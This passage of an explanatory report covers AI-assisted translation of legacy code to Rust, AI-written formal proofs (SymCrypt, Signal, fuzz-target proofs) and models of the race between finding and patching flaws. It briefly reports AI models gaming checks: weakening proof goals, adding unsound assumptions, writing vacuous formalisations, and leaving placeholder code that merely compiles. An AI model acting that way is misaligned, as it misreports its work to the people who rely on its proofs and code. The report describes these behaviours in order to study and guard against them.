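The alternative is to translate the old code. DARPA (2024) announced a research programme for this called TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust). The programme aims for automatic translations as good as a skilled Rust developer's, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the results. Barrett-Wilt (2025) reports in *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* that a team from four universities received $5 million of the funding.

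IFP's proposed "Great Refactor" would use such tools to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code before 2030, at a cost of about $100 million over five years. The money would mostly pay for experts to choose the libraries, check the translations and help maintainers adopt them. IFP estimates that this would save about $2 billion, assuming that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities and that each incident costs $4.8 million. VulnCheck's ratio of about 1.4% would imply larger savings, though it isn't quite the same measure. An article summarised by daily.dev lists raising the $100 million among the project's main challenges.

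In December 2025 Galen Hunt, a senior engineer at Microsoft, wrote that his goal was to eliminate all C and C++ from the company by 2030. He had in mind a speed of one million lines of code per engineer per month (ITPro, *‘1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code’*). After many readers concluded that Microsoft would rewrite Windows with AI, Hunt explained that this was a research project and that the company had no such plan (Tech Newsday, *Microsoft engineer sparks debate with goal to eliminate C and C++*, 2025).

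### What AI translation has achieved

Researchers judge a translation mainly by whether it compiles, how many tests it passes and how much unsafe code it contains. *Req2Rust* and *SpeC2Rust*, two systems from late 2026, both use versions of these measures. Compiling is the easiest to achieve, because the model can use the compiler's error messages to get the code to build, even if the code doesn't do its job.

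Arvinte and Cornelius saw this when their tool translated a command-line program based on libgit2, a library for tracking changes to files. They deliberately withheld the program's tests. The tool produced about 116,000 lines of Rust that compiled with no unsafe code, but several commands crashed immediately. In places the model had written only a placeholder instead of working code. Repairs took eight hours of a developer's time and $6.50 of AI use, after which a benchmark ran without crashing and one command gave exactly the right output. The repairs were cheap, but these two checks do not establish that the rest of the program works.

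Access to test results helped the same tool slightly. On 80 small C projects from TRACTOR, it passed every test for 75 when the model had the results as it worked, and for 73 when it did not. But tests may miss errors. Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, translated six interpreters, which are programs that run code written in another language. All six translations passed every test the system had been given, but only 62% to 92% of tests it had not seen.

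The largest of these translations is of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from Zig to Rust. Zig, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, some writing code and others looking for mistakes in it, and finished in 11 days. Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, but other companies have since started using the Rust version.

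| Translation | Original size | Tests passed | Unsafe code | AI cost per original line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six interpreters (Wang and colleagues) | 6,000–23,000 lines of C each | All supplied tests, 62–92% of unseen ones | None | About 8 cents |
| libgit2 program (Arvinte and Cornelius) | 112,000 lines of C | Tests withheld | None | About 2 cents |
| Bun (Sumner) | 535,496 lines of Zig | All | About 4% of lines | About 31 cents |

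The costs leave out people's time, and the 8-cent figure is based on the assumption that the smallest interpreter was the cheapest and the largest the most expensive. Safe code can also run more slowly. Most of the rewritten interpreters took 28% to 51% longer to run than the originals, though Bun became slightly faster.

Bun's unsafe code matters less than the number of unsafe blocks suggests. An AI-generated audit by Bun (2026) counted 13,365 unsafe blocks in May and judged that about 9,300 could become safe code. Even if each unsafe line were as risky as a line of C, code with 4% unsafe lines would have about 96% fewer memory flaws than the same amount of C. Vander Stoep finds that unsafe lines in Android are less risky than that. But Bun also relies on large C and C++ libraries that the rewrite left in place, including its JavaScript engine.

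### How long 100 million lines would take

The Bun team translated about 49,000 lines a day, or almost 1.5 million a month, which is faster than Hunt's target. At that speed, one team would need 5.6 years to translate the Great Refactor's 100 million lines, and ten teams would need less than seven months. The AI would cost about $31 million at Bun's price per line, well within the proposed budget.

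Testing takes longer than translating. Sumner merged the Rust version into Bun's main code on 14 May 2026. On 19 July, 66 days later, Willison (2026) found that ordinary users could still get it only as a test release, although Anthropic had been using it in its own coding product since June. Suppose each team spends 11 days translating a program of Bun's size and 66 days testing it before starting the next. The 100 million lines equal about 187 such programs, so ten teams would need:

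187 × (11 + 66) / 10 ≈ 1,440 days

Ten teams starting in January 2027 would finish in December 2030. Finishing before 2030 would take 14 teams. An AI that translated code twice as fast would save the ten teams only about 100 days, because testing takes most of the time.

This estimate may be too long, since a team could start on the next program while users try out the last one. It may also be too short, because Bun was unusually easy to check. Its tests make more than a million checks and were written in a language that works with both versions. Many C libraries have patchy tests that are hard to reuse with Rust. AI can write new ones. In Arvinte and Cornelius' trial, Claude Mythos Preview wrote tests that covered a median of 91% of the possible paths at each decision point in 68 libraries, at a median cost of $4.20 per library. But those libraries had at most 3,500 lines each, and passing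 tests is weaker evidence than a proof that the two versions behave identically.

van Deursen, in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, doubts that Microsoft's methods will help with the old systems behind taxes, payments and social security. Microsoft probably starts with extensive automated tests, he argues, and would still have to invest heavily.

Users then have to install the rewritten code. Ubuntu's commands for copying, moving and deleting files switched to Rust in version 26.10, released in October 2026. An organisation that installs only Ubuntu's long-term versions, which come out every two years, will get the change in April 2028. With the same 18-month delay, code that the ten teams finished in December 2030 would reach such users in mid-2032. Some equipment cannot take new software at all.

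Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, so a general rewrite of old code would come too late to prevent a window of vulnerability, though it could help to end one. Rewriting the most exposed code first would bring some of the benefit forward. Google has already replaced the parts of Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, that read PNG images, web fonts and JSON, a common data format. These parts are small and constantly handle files from strangers. Google's security team has also used AI to rewrite giflib, a library that reads GIF images. The new version is about as fast as the old one, but the work needed human oversight, according to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026).

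### Flaws in AI-written code

Some teams use AI to remove old flaws, but many more use it to write new code, which can have flaws of its own. The Bun port introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work but broke), or about 24 per million lines of Rust. The team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a line that checked for an error also added a file to a list. Zig ran the line in every version of the program, but Rust dropped it from the version for users, so the file never reached the list. That mistake broke a convenience for developers, but dropping a line that checked users' permissions could have let an attacker in.

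AI can also write memory errors in Rust. In Bun, one copy of Claude wrote code that passed memory to a C library and then freed it while the library was still using it. The code compiled and looked plausible, but another copy caught the mistake before the merge. The audit in May also flagged functions labelled safe that could still cause memory errors.

Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the first Rust version fixes, compared with the 19 regressions. The team could have fixed some of those bugs without changing language, and people have had less time to find bugs in the new code. Still, the rewrite removed far more known bugs than it added.

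The balance for software as a whole is much less certain, because regressions in one port do not show how often AI-written code in general has vulnerabilities. As a rough estimate, translating 20 million lines a year of C and C++ code with Android's historical flaw density would remove about 20,000 memory flaws a year. If new AI-written code had 100 vulnerabilities of all kinds per million lines, 200 million new lines a year would cancel that gain. The Bun port added about a million lines in 11 days, so six teams working at that pace all year would write that much.

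The industry can easily write more code than six such teams, so AI may well add more flaws than rewriting removes. Some flaws would matter more than others, because a flaw in a widely used library endangers everyone who relies on it, while much new code runs in only one organisation. Developers can also scan new code before release, when they can fix flaws without anyone having to install an update.

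The language used for new code is probably the easiest part of this to change. In 2025 IFP named the shortage of Rust experts as an obstacle to adoption, but AI models can already write Rust, so a team needs fewer people who can. People still have to review the code, but Vander Stoep reports that at Google, Rust changes to Android spend about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and that developers have to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often.

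## Proving software correct

Tests of a rewritten program can miss errors that formal verification would catch, because a proof covers every possible input. For decades such proofs were too expensive for almost all software, but AI made them much cheaper in 2026.

### A proof about one small function

Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, verified Rust code for SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows. They illustrate the method with a tiny function that finds the remainder after dividing a whole number x by 3,329. Its verification has four parts:

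- The specification requires that for every x below 6,658 (twice 3,329), the function finishes without an error and returns the right remainder.
- The code multiplies x by 1,290,168, divides by 2^32 and rounds down, which gives 0 or 1. It then subtracts 3,329 from x that many times.
- The proof establishes that no step produces a number the computer can't store, and that the result is the remainder.
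- The checker is the kernel of Lean, a language for writing proofs. This small program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic.

For x = 5,000, the multiplication and division give about 1.5, which rounds down to 1, and 5,000 − 3,329 = 1,671 is the correct remainder. If the programmer typed 1,290,167 by mistake, the function would be wrong for only one of the 6,658 permitted inputs, 3,329, and a hundred random tests would miss the error more than 98% of the time. No one could validly prove the function correct, though, because a proof must cover every permitted input. A computer could try all 6,658 inputs here, but a function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, too many to try.

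The guarantee holds only if the specification is right and the rest of the program never passes the function an x of 6,658 or more. Ho and colleagues also trust the tools that translate Rust into Lean, the Rust compiler, the processor and Lean's kernel. Their proofs don't cover side channels, such as the time a calculation takes, which can let an attacker work out a secret key.

Writing correctness proofs is unusually good work for AI because nobody has to trust whoever wrote them. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model makes up nonsense, since the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

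### The cost before AI

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system) with 8,700 lines of C. Its proof took 200,000 lines and 20 person-years, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), a summary of Kleppmann's argument. At an assumed $200,000 per person-year, the proof cost about $460 per line of C.

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* reports that CompCert, a verified C compiler, took six person-years of work. Its proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

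Larger programs may cost more per line. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* combines two studies, based on limited data, to suggest that the effort grows with the square of a program's length. With seL4 rounded up to 10,000 lines, a program of n lines would take:

20 × (n / 10,000)² person-years

That gives 2,000 person-years for 100,000 lines. Linux has about 40 million lines. By the same scaling, proving it correct would take 128 million person-years, even starting from the eight person-years that seL4's developers think repeating their proof would take.

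### What AI proved in 2026

In March 2026 *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reported that two reasoning models had failed to prove a typical theorem from seL4, though each was given only about a minute. But models were already useful to experts. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, used Claude to help verify a safety checker for Move, a language for blockchain programs. This took him 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI, according to a presentation by Lean (2026). He still had to find the new proof strategies himself.

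By September the experts were doing much less of the proving. At the start of the SymCrypt project, one part of a single algorithm had taken Ho and colleagues about six months. By the end, an agent needed about a week, plus a few days of human review, to specify, write and verify an entire new algorithm. They estimate that verification cost an average of a few dollars per line of Rust. That is roughly a hundredth of the seL4 figure, but the estimate leaves out the experts' time, and Rust rules out many of the memory problems that made seL4's C code hard to verify.

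Anthropic and the verification company Theorem then tried to verify existing C and C++ libraries, as Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes. They started from the libraries' fuzz tests, which each send random data to one entry point. Claude had to prove that no input under 64 MB could cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. It succeeded for 239 entry points in 123 libraries within a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

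OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found and patched hundreds of bugs along the way that fuzzing had missed. But Claude could not prove some of the targets.

On 10 November, Google DeepMind published proofs about Signal, whose encryption protocol WhatsApp also uses. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved that the compiled code for one-to-one chats provides several security guarantees. One is forward secrecy, which means someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. The work took four weeks. The agents found no new flaws, but when the researchers put two old ones back into the code, proofs showed that each broke a security guarantee, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026).

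| Project | What the proofs cover | Lines of proof | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, without AI | Full behaviour of 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 | 20 person-years |
| SymCrypt | Full behaviour of 16,680 lines of Rust | 125,000 | A few dollars per line of Rust |
| Anthropic and Theorem | No crashes at 239 entry points | 180 million | A few weeks |
| Signal | Security of one-to-one chats | 6.5 million | Four weeks |

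Anthropic's proofs are 900 times as long as seL4's but establish much less about each program, because they rule out crashes but not most logic errors. They are long partly because they verify compiled code, which has many more steps than the source. Verifying compiled code also removes the need to trust the compiler.

Anthropic compiled the libraries for RISC-V, a processor design that few ordinary computers use, so the guarantee doesn't automatically extend to the versions on people's laptops and phones. DeepMind used the instruction set of modern phones, but it verified a small test program linked to Signal's library. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists group chats, the phone apps, side channels and key generation among the parts the proofs leave out.

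### The specification problem

As proofs get easier to produce, more of the remaining work is deciding what to prove. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) distinguish two ways a valid proof can mislead. The proof may be about a model that doesn't match the real program, or the specification may not require what people want. Their employer sells verification services, but they support the argument with outside tests.

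In one test, researchers asked leading AI models to describe real systems in a formal language. The descriptions scored near 100% for correct grammar, but only about 46% for matching how the code behaves. When asked to describe a program called Etcd, Claude essentially reproduced the specification from a well-known paper on the method Etcd uses. Its description passed every check but contained little that was specific to Etcd.

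Another test asked models to formalise a false statement: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). One model's version restricted x to natural numbers. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so any conclusion follows logically from that condition, even a false one. A proof that the document server protects every file belonging to two departments would be worthless for the same reason if each file belonged to only one.

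Ho and colleagues found that even when models are given a fixed goal to prove, they still try to cheat by weakening the goal or adding unsound assumptions. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) also reports false successes, and uses automatic checks to block the known tricks by rejecting any change to the human-written requirements. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) adds manual inspection of a random sample of proofs.

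An incomplete specification can be a problem even when the agent doesn't cheat. On *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole verified programs, Sonnet 5 proved all 109 required properties of one program when it could write the code itself, and 81 when it had to use the supplied code. The strongest agents often replaced a difficult algorithm with one that was easier to reason about. This is fine unless the original was chosen for its speed and the specification left out that requirement.

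In *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that compressing and then decompressing a file always restores the original. This property is useful, but a program that left every file unchanged would also have it.

Cryptography and compression are the easy cases because public standards describe exactly what the code should do. Ho and colleagues could copy those standards into Lean almost line by line, and the essential part came to 2,827 lines. Most software has no such standard. According to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), logic bugs break implicit rules about how a program should work. To prove that the document server has no logic bugs, somebody would first have to write those rules down. AI can draft them, but only the organisation can decide what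 they should be, such as whether an employee who changes department keeps access to old files.

The Signal proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, which people have to check because a mistake in them could make the guarantee meaningless. At an assumed 100 lines an hour, one person would need six and a half weeks to read them, longer than the whole project took. The processor description can be reused, though, so the next project on the same kind of chip should have less to review.

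### Where the flaws were

Verification revealed several mistakes in the SymCrypt code. One function should have returned 255 if two lists were identical and 0 if they differed, but it shifted a number by 8 bits instead of 16, so it returned other values for some lists that differed. That could have leaked information about a secret. Another function sometimes produced a few wrong bytes when a program requested its output in several pieces. SymCrypt's team had found this second mistake independently by comparing the outputs of different versions, so good testing catches some of the same flaws.

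Verified software can still have flaws, which tend to be in the parts that people had to trust. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites a 2024 study that found ten specification bugs in real libraries, one of them in an Amazon encryption library. The proof checker can also be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that Lean had a soundness bug, which can let a checker accept a proof of something false. It concludes that a Lean proof is still an important signal, but that AI-written ones need further tests first. One safeguard is to run a proof through a second checker written by other people, and Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, says that several independent checkers, called kernels, exist.

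Verifying one part of a system also doesn't protect the rest of it. A criminal who takes over someone's phone can read the messages on the screen, even if Signal's encryption code is correct. A flawless implementation of an encryption method doesn't help if someone breaks the method itself.

### Getting verified code into use

Verified software has often attracted few users. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified program for secure internet connections, but most developers stayed with OpenSSL, partly because switching would have meant rewriting their applications. CompCert and seL4 are used mainly in a few safety-critical products.

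Verification has done much better in cryptographic libraries. Ho and colleagues list verified code in Firefox, Signal, OpenSSH and many Amazon services. They think engineers worry about being unable to maintain code that a verification tool generates, so they designed their method to verify code that programmers wrote. Microsoft's SymCrypt team plans to ship the verified versions of two algorithms. About 45% of the verified Rust is experimental code that Microsoft doesn't distribute.

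The speed of verified code is less of an obstacle than it was. SymCrypt's verified version of SHA-3, a standard algorithm, is 8% faster than the old C code, although its verified version of SHA-2, another standard algorithm, is about 40% slower. Maintenance may be a harder problem, since any change to the code can break its proof. AI can repair many proofs, but when a new feature changes what the program should do, someone also has to update and review the specification.

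### How much software could be verified

Optimists think verification could end the race to patch. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that if AI automates the proofs, security may come to depend on proving that flaws are absent. A proof rules out every flaw it covers, including those nobody has found, however capable the attacking model is. Kleppmann adds that people will need proofs anyway to trust the growing amount of AI-written code. In *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, Schneier (2026) called DeepMind's work "a good thing".

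Sceptics reply that easily produced proofs will lead to many guarantees that nobody has examined. They also expect habit, old equipment and a lack of funding to slow adoption. Everyone benefits when a shared library is verified, but its maintainers bear most of the cost.

Much of this disagreement depends on which flaws people have in mind. The optimists' case is strong for memory errors, which cause most of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. The rule against them is the same for every program, so nobody has to work out a new specification. For mistakes in permissions and business rules, the sceptics are probably right that specifications will hold the work back for years.

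The other large uncertainty is how the cost of a proof grows with the length of the code. Suppose the SymCrypt proofs cost $5 per line, or about $83,000 in total. If the cost per line stays the same, proofs would cost about $750,000 for libcurl, the 149,000-line library behind curl, and $200 million for Linux. If the total cost grows with the square of the length, they would cost about $6.7 million for libcurl and $480 billion for Linux.

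SymCrypt provides a little evidence that proofs take less work when they can build on earlier ones. One component, HPKE, builds on most of the others but needed only 5.7 lines of proof per line of Rust, compared with an average of 7.5. Its proofs could reuse what the agents had already established about the other parts. But HPKE has only about 1,100 lines, and Linux runs many processes at once, which makes it much harder to reason about. Even the version of seL4 for several processor cores remains unverified.

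*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* considered a three- to tenfold speed-up from AI most plausible over the next few years, and advised staying well below 500,000 lines. The SymCrypt and Signal results make that look too cautious. A reasonable estimate now would be:

| By the end of | Probably verified | Probably not yet verified |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Major cryptographic libraries, and small libraries that read standard formats such as compressed files | Large programs with many processes running at once |
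| 2031 | Programs the size of libcurl or the database SQLite, and the most exposed parts of browsers and operating systems | Whole browsers and operating systems |
| 2036 | Absence of memory errors in whole browsers and operating systems | The full behaviour of most business software |

The first row mostly extends work already under way. The other two are much less certain, and could come years earlier if AI keeps improving at its 2026 pace or much later if costs grow with the square of the length. The dates are for when a proof exists, and users may still have to install changed code after that.

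In 2026, attackers mostly got in through software that is harder to verify, such as PaperCut's print manager and BeyondTrust's remote-access software. No public standard describes everything these programs should refuse to do.

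## Mathematical models of the race

Most software will stay unverified for years, so its safety depends on how quickly people find, fix and exploit its flaws. Mathematical models can combine these rates to calculate when defenders catch up. The results are only as reliable as the inputs, and nobody has measured some of the most important inputs.

### Whether finding flaws helps at all

In 2004 the security researcher Eric Rescorla questioned whether defenders should be looking for flaws in the first place. Once a researcher publishes a flaw and its fix, attackers use it against everyone who hasn't updated. If the researcher keeps quiet, perhaps nobody else will ever find it. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* turns this into an inequality. Publishing reduces the expected cost of attacks only if:

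p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

Here C_pub is the cost of attacks after publication, C_priv is the extra cost if attackers first use the flaw in secret, and p is the chance that an attacker would otherwise have found it.

Suppose attacks after publication cost £4 million (C_pub) and secret attacks would add £1 million. Publishing is then worthwhile only if p, the probability that attackers find the flaw independently, is above 80%. If automatic updates cut C_pub to £1 million, the threshold falls to 50%. AI strengthens the case for publishing by raising p, because attackers with a similar model may find the same flaw. But it also raises the threshold by increasing C_pub, because attackers can turn a published fix into an exploit sooner.

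Rescorla tried to estimate p from how quickly flaws run out. If searching depletes the supply of flaws, discoveries in any one version of a program should become rarer as it ages. He looked at Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, and found no clear decline in any of them. The estimate most favourable to flaw-hunting was that searchers would find half of the flaws in about two and a half years, but the data were also consistent with no depletion. He concluded that there was little evidence that publishing flaws was worth the effort, though he thought research into finding them automatically might well be worthwhile.

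Ozment and Schechter replied in 2006 with more careful data in *Milk or Wine*. They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, and traced each flaw back through old versions of the code to find when it entered. Between May 1998 and November 2005, people reported 140 flaws, 87 of which had been in the code from the start of the study. Reports of these old flaws slowed from about one every 20 days to one every 42. The best-fitting model implied that people had found 68% of all the old flaws.

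So the number of undiscovered old flaws was falling, but slowly. Half of the old flaws that people reported took at least 2.6 years to surface. Ozment's earlier paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, had predicted faster depletion, but he withdrew that estimate in favour of the new one. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, later extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. It found that both programs became more secure with age, though newer developers did not necessarily write safer code.

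Fewer reports can also mean that people searched less, and Ozment and Schechter had no record of how hard people had searched. Their 68% covers only flaws that people could find with the methods of the time. The 23-year-old OpenBSD flaw that OpenAI reported in 2026 must have entered the code around 2003, during the study.

### How long a flaw stays secret

Rescorla's p depends on how often two people find the same flaw. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and her colleagues at RAND measured this collision rate for more than 200 zero-days from a private research group. They defined it as the percentage of flaws that somebody else independently discovers and discloses in a given period.

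Herr and Ablon's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* gives an average zero-day lifetime of 6.9 years and a collision rate of 5.7% a year. A quarter of the zero-days lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years, according to SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown ‘zero-day’ flaws hang around a long time* (2017).

These figures don't fit a single constant rate. An average life of 6.9 years would require about 13.5% of the remaining flaws to become public each year, more than twice the reported collision rate. Herr and Ablon warn that the rate depends heavily on the length of the period studied.

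At either rate, somebody else is unlikely to find and publish a flaw during a normal embargo. In the invented example, the company took 43 days to release a fix for the document server. The chance of somebody else finding and publishing the flaw in that time would be 0.7% at the lower rate and 1.7% at the higher one. If AI made independent discovery ten times as frequent, the chance would be between 7% and 16%, and long embargoes would be much harder to justify.

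Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that RAND's sample was small and possibly unusual. RAND measured how often flaws became public, but defenders mostly want to know how often an enemy finds one and keeps it secret. Other estimates differ. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) cites earlier rediscovery rates of 1% to 9% and a later study that found higher ones. In its own data on Chromium and Firefox, the chance of rediscovery differed significantly between types of flaw, so an average can hide flaws that many people would find quickly. All these studies predate the AI searches of 2026, and the duplicates defenders have seen since don't yet give a yearly rate.

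### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that when attackers and defenders both increase their efforts, the increase tends to favour attackers if both sides are doing little and defenders if both are doing a lot.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, attackers and defenders each find a share p of them independently, and defenders immediately fix what they find. The number of flaws that attackers can use is, on average:

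100 × p × (1 − p)

If each side finds 1% of the flaws, attackers have about one usable flaw. At 50% they have 25, and at 99% they are back to about one. Better AI for everyone would therefore make the program less safe at first and safer later.

The later stage is hard to reach because attackers need only one flaw. When both sides find 99% of the flaws, there is still a 63% chance that attackers have found at least one that defenders missed. At 99.9%, the chance falls to about 10%. The calculation leaves out new flaws and the time repairs take, both of which make things worse for defenders.

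In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, Lohn and Jackson (2022) modelled the race between patching and exploitation. They found that automatically writing exploits would help attackers more than automatically writing patches would help defenders, but that installing patches faster could matter more than either. The hospital in the invented example fits this result, since most of its delay came after the company released the fix.

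### A pool that refills

Rescorla studied fixed versions of programs, which can only lose flaws if the patches add none. Most software today changes constantly, and new code replaces some of the flaws that people remove, as *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) points out. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, builds this into a model with two stocks: U, the latent flaws, and B, the backlog of flaws that defenders know about but haven't fixed. In a simplified form:

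dU/dt = new flaws − k × U

dB/dt = k × U − repairs

Here k is the share of the latent pool that defenders find each month. Repairs can't exceed the defenders' capacity. Faghani also allows for flaws that disappear when an organisation retires or rewrites software, and for reports that need no action.

Suppose a collection of programs has 10,000 undiscovered flaws, and programmers add 100 more each month. Defenders could repair 300 a month but find only 1% of them, or 100, so the total stays at 10,000 even though they fix every flaw they find.

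Then AI raises discovery from 1% to 10% of the pool a month. Defenders start finding flaws at a rate of 1,000 a month, and the pool drains towards 1,000, the level at which 10% of it equals the 100 new flaws. Solving the equation for U gives:

U(t) = 1,000 + 9,000e^(−0.1t)

Discoveries per month = 100 + 900e^(−0.1t)

The backlog grows for as long as discoveries exceed 300 a month. Adding up the difference gives its size until it clears:

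B(t) = 9,000(1 − e^(−0.1t)) − 200t

The backlog of flaws peaks near 4,000 in month 15 and clears around month 44. The table also includes one case with doubled repair capacity and another in which programmers using AI write code faster and add 400 flaws a month.

| New flaws a month | Repair capacity a month | Peak backlog | Backlog clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | About 4,000, in month 15 | Month 44 |
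| 100 | 600 | About 1,060, in month 6 | Month 13 |
| 400 | 300 | Keeps growing | Never |
| 400 | 600 | About 1,800, in month 11 | Month 28 |

Doubling repair capacity from 300 to 600 flaws a month clears the backlog 2.5 times as fast. With 100 new flaws a month, the first 100 repairs only keep the total from rising, which leaves 200 repairs a month for old flaws at the lower capacity and 500 at the higher.

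Better discovery alone would achieve much less. If AI found 20% of the pool each month instead of 10%, and defenders could still repair only 300 flaws a month, the backlog would peak at about 6,250. At either discovery rate, the total number of flaws, known and unknown, would fall by 200 a month until the backlog cleared.

Faghani separates the initial surge from the long run. The surge depends on how many old flaws there are and how suddenly AI exposes them. In the long run, defenders keep up only if they can repair flaws as fast as programmers add them, not counting flaws that disappear when code is rewritten or retired. The quality of new code therefore matters at least as much as the number of old flaws, which gets more attention.

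A growing backlog doesn't necessarily mean software is getting more dangerous. In the first row of the table, the total number of flaws drops from 10,000 to about 7,000 by month 15, when the backlog peaks.

Known flaws may be more dangerous than undiscovered ones, though. Sistany (2026) argues in *After Cheap Discovery* that a company's list of confirmed, unfixed flaws is worth more to an attacker than its source code, because the company has already found the flaws. Someone who stole the list in month 15 would get 4,000 flaws at once.

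Sistany also argues that the flaws in the queue differ in difficulty and danger. Organisations tend to fix the easy flaws first. The hard ones often lie in the basic design of a system, where many other parts depend on the mistake, and they can be especially useful to attackers. Suppose a backlog has 900 flaws that take a day each to fix and 100 that take 20 days each. A team with 900 working days could clear 90% of the backlog by fixing only the easy flaws. If each hard flaw is five times as dangerous as an easy one, about 36% of the danger would remain.

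Sistany acknowledges exceptions to the pattern. For example, a memory error in code that reads files from strangers may be easy to fix and very valuable to attackers. Still, a model that counts flaws will probably make defenders look better off than they are.

### When a break-in spreads

Faghani's model also covers what happens after an attacker gets into one system. It treats an organisation as a network in which, for example, a shared password or an open connection links two systems. A larger backlog makes each system easier to break into from its neighbours. A small intrusion dies out if:

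κ × ρ(M) < δ_c

M is a table of how easily an intruder can move between each pair of systems, and ρ(M), its largest eigenvalue, measures how easily an intrusion spreads through the whole network. κ scales the overall strength of the links, and δ_c is the rate at which staff clean up compromised systems. Fixing flaws and dividing the network into separate parts (segmentation) both reduce ρ(M).

Faghani simulated 260 systems over 70 time steps. The table covers the case where the network has a few heavily connected hubs and AI makes discovery eight times as fast. The risk score gives more weight to important systems.

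| Defence | Backlog | Risk score | Largest compromised cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair capacity doubled | 0.330 | 0.657 | 0.587 |
| Links weakened by 60% | 0.883 | 0.828 | 0.790 |
| Both | 0.343 | 0.623 | 0.548 |

With neither defence, the largest cluster scored 0.838. Doubling the repair rate worked better than segmentation on every measure, and adding segmentation lowered the risk only a little more. These results are hard to reconcile with Faghani's abstract, which stresses that segmentation can limit the spread of a break-in in such networks more than faster repair alone.

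The table doesn't show that repair is better in general either. Doubling a repair team and weakening every link by 60% may cost very different amounts. The simulated conditions were also extremely hostile. Even with both defences in place, the intruders held a fifth of the network, weighted by importance, within about two and a half time steps.

The model's most important limitation is that only known flaws put a system at risk, while latent ones do no harm. Faster discovery therefore increases the danger almost by construction. In reality, attackers with AI can find latent flaws too. Faghani acknowledges that the simulation is synthetic and treats its results as a check on how the model behaves, not as a measurement of real risk.

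### When attackers multiply

Cosandal and colleagues model the attackers more directly. In their main model, attackers who discover a flaw draw in others, for instance by sharing a tool. Each attacker attracts new ones at a rate λ, and each exploits the flaw at a rate θ and then leaves. The number of attackers therefore grows at the rate λ − θ.

Defenders discover each flaw at a rate δ and add it to a queue for patching. They can patch flaws at a rate μ, and new flaws arrive at a rate γ, so their spare patching rate is μ − γ. If 0.8 flaws arrive each month and defenders can patch one, the spare rate is 0.2 a month, and a flaw takes an average of five months from joining the queue to being fixed. If defenders could patch two a month, the average would drop to 25 days.

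The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if both of these conditions hold:

λ − θ < δ

λ − θ < μ − γ

The number of attackers targeting a flaw grows exponentially with the time it stays open, while the number of flaws that stay open that long falls exponentially. If the growth is faster than the decline, a few very long-lived flaws collect so many exploits that the average number per flaw grows without limit.

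Cosandal and colleagues then ask what happens if AI doubles the abilities of both sides. In their example, the average number of exploits per flaw rises from 34 to infinity. The outcome depends on which rates they double. They double the rate at which attackers arrive and attract others, the defenders' discovery rate and the patching rate, but leave the arrival of new flaws and the exploit rate θ unchanged. The last two rows of the table use other values in their formula.

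| Scenario | Attacker growth | Discovery rate | Spare patching rate | Average exploits per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
| Doubling by Cosandal and colleagues | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | Unlimited |
| The same, with θ also doubled | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 6.6 |
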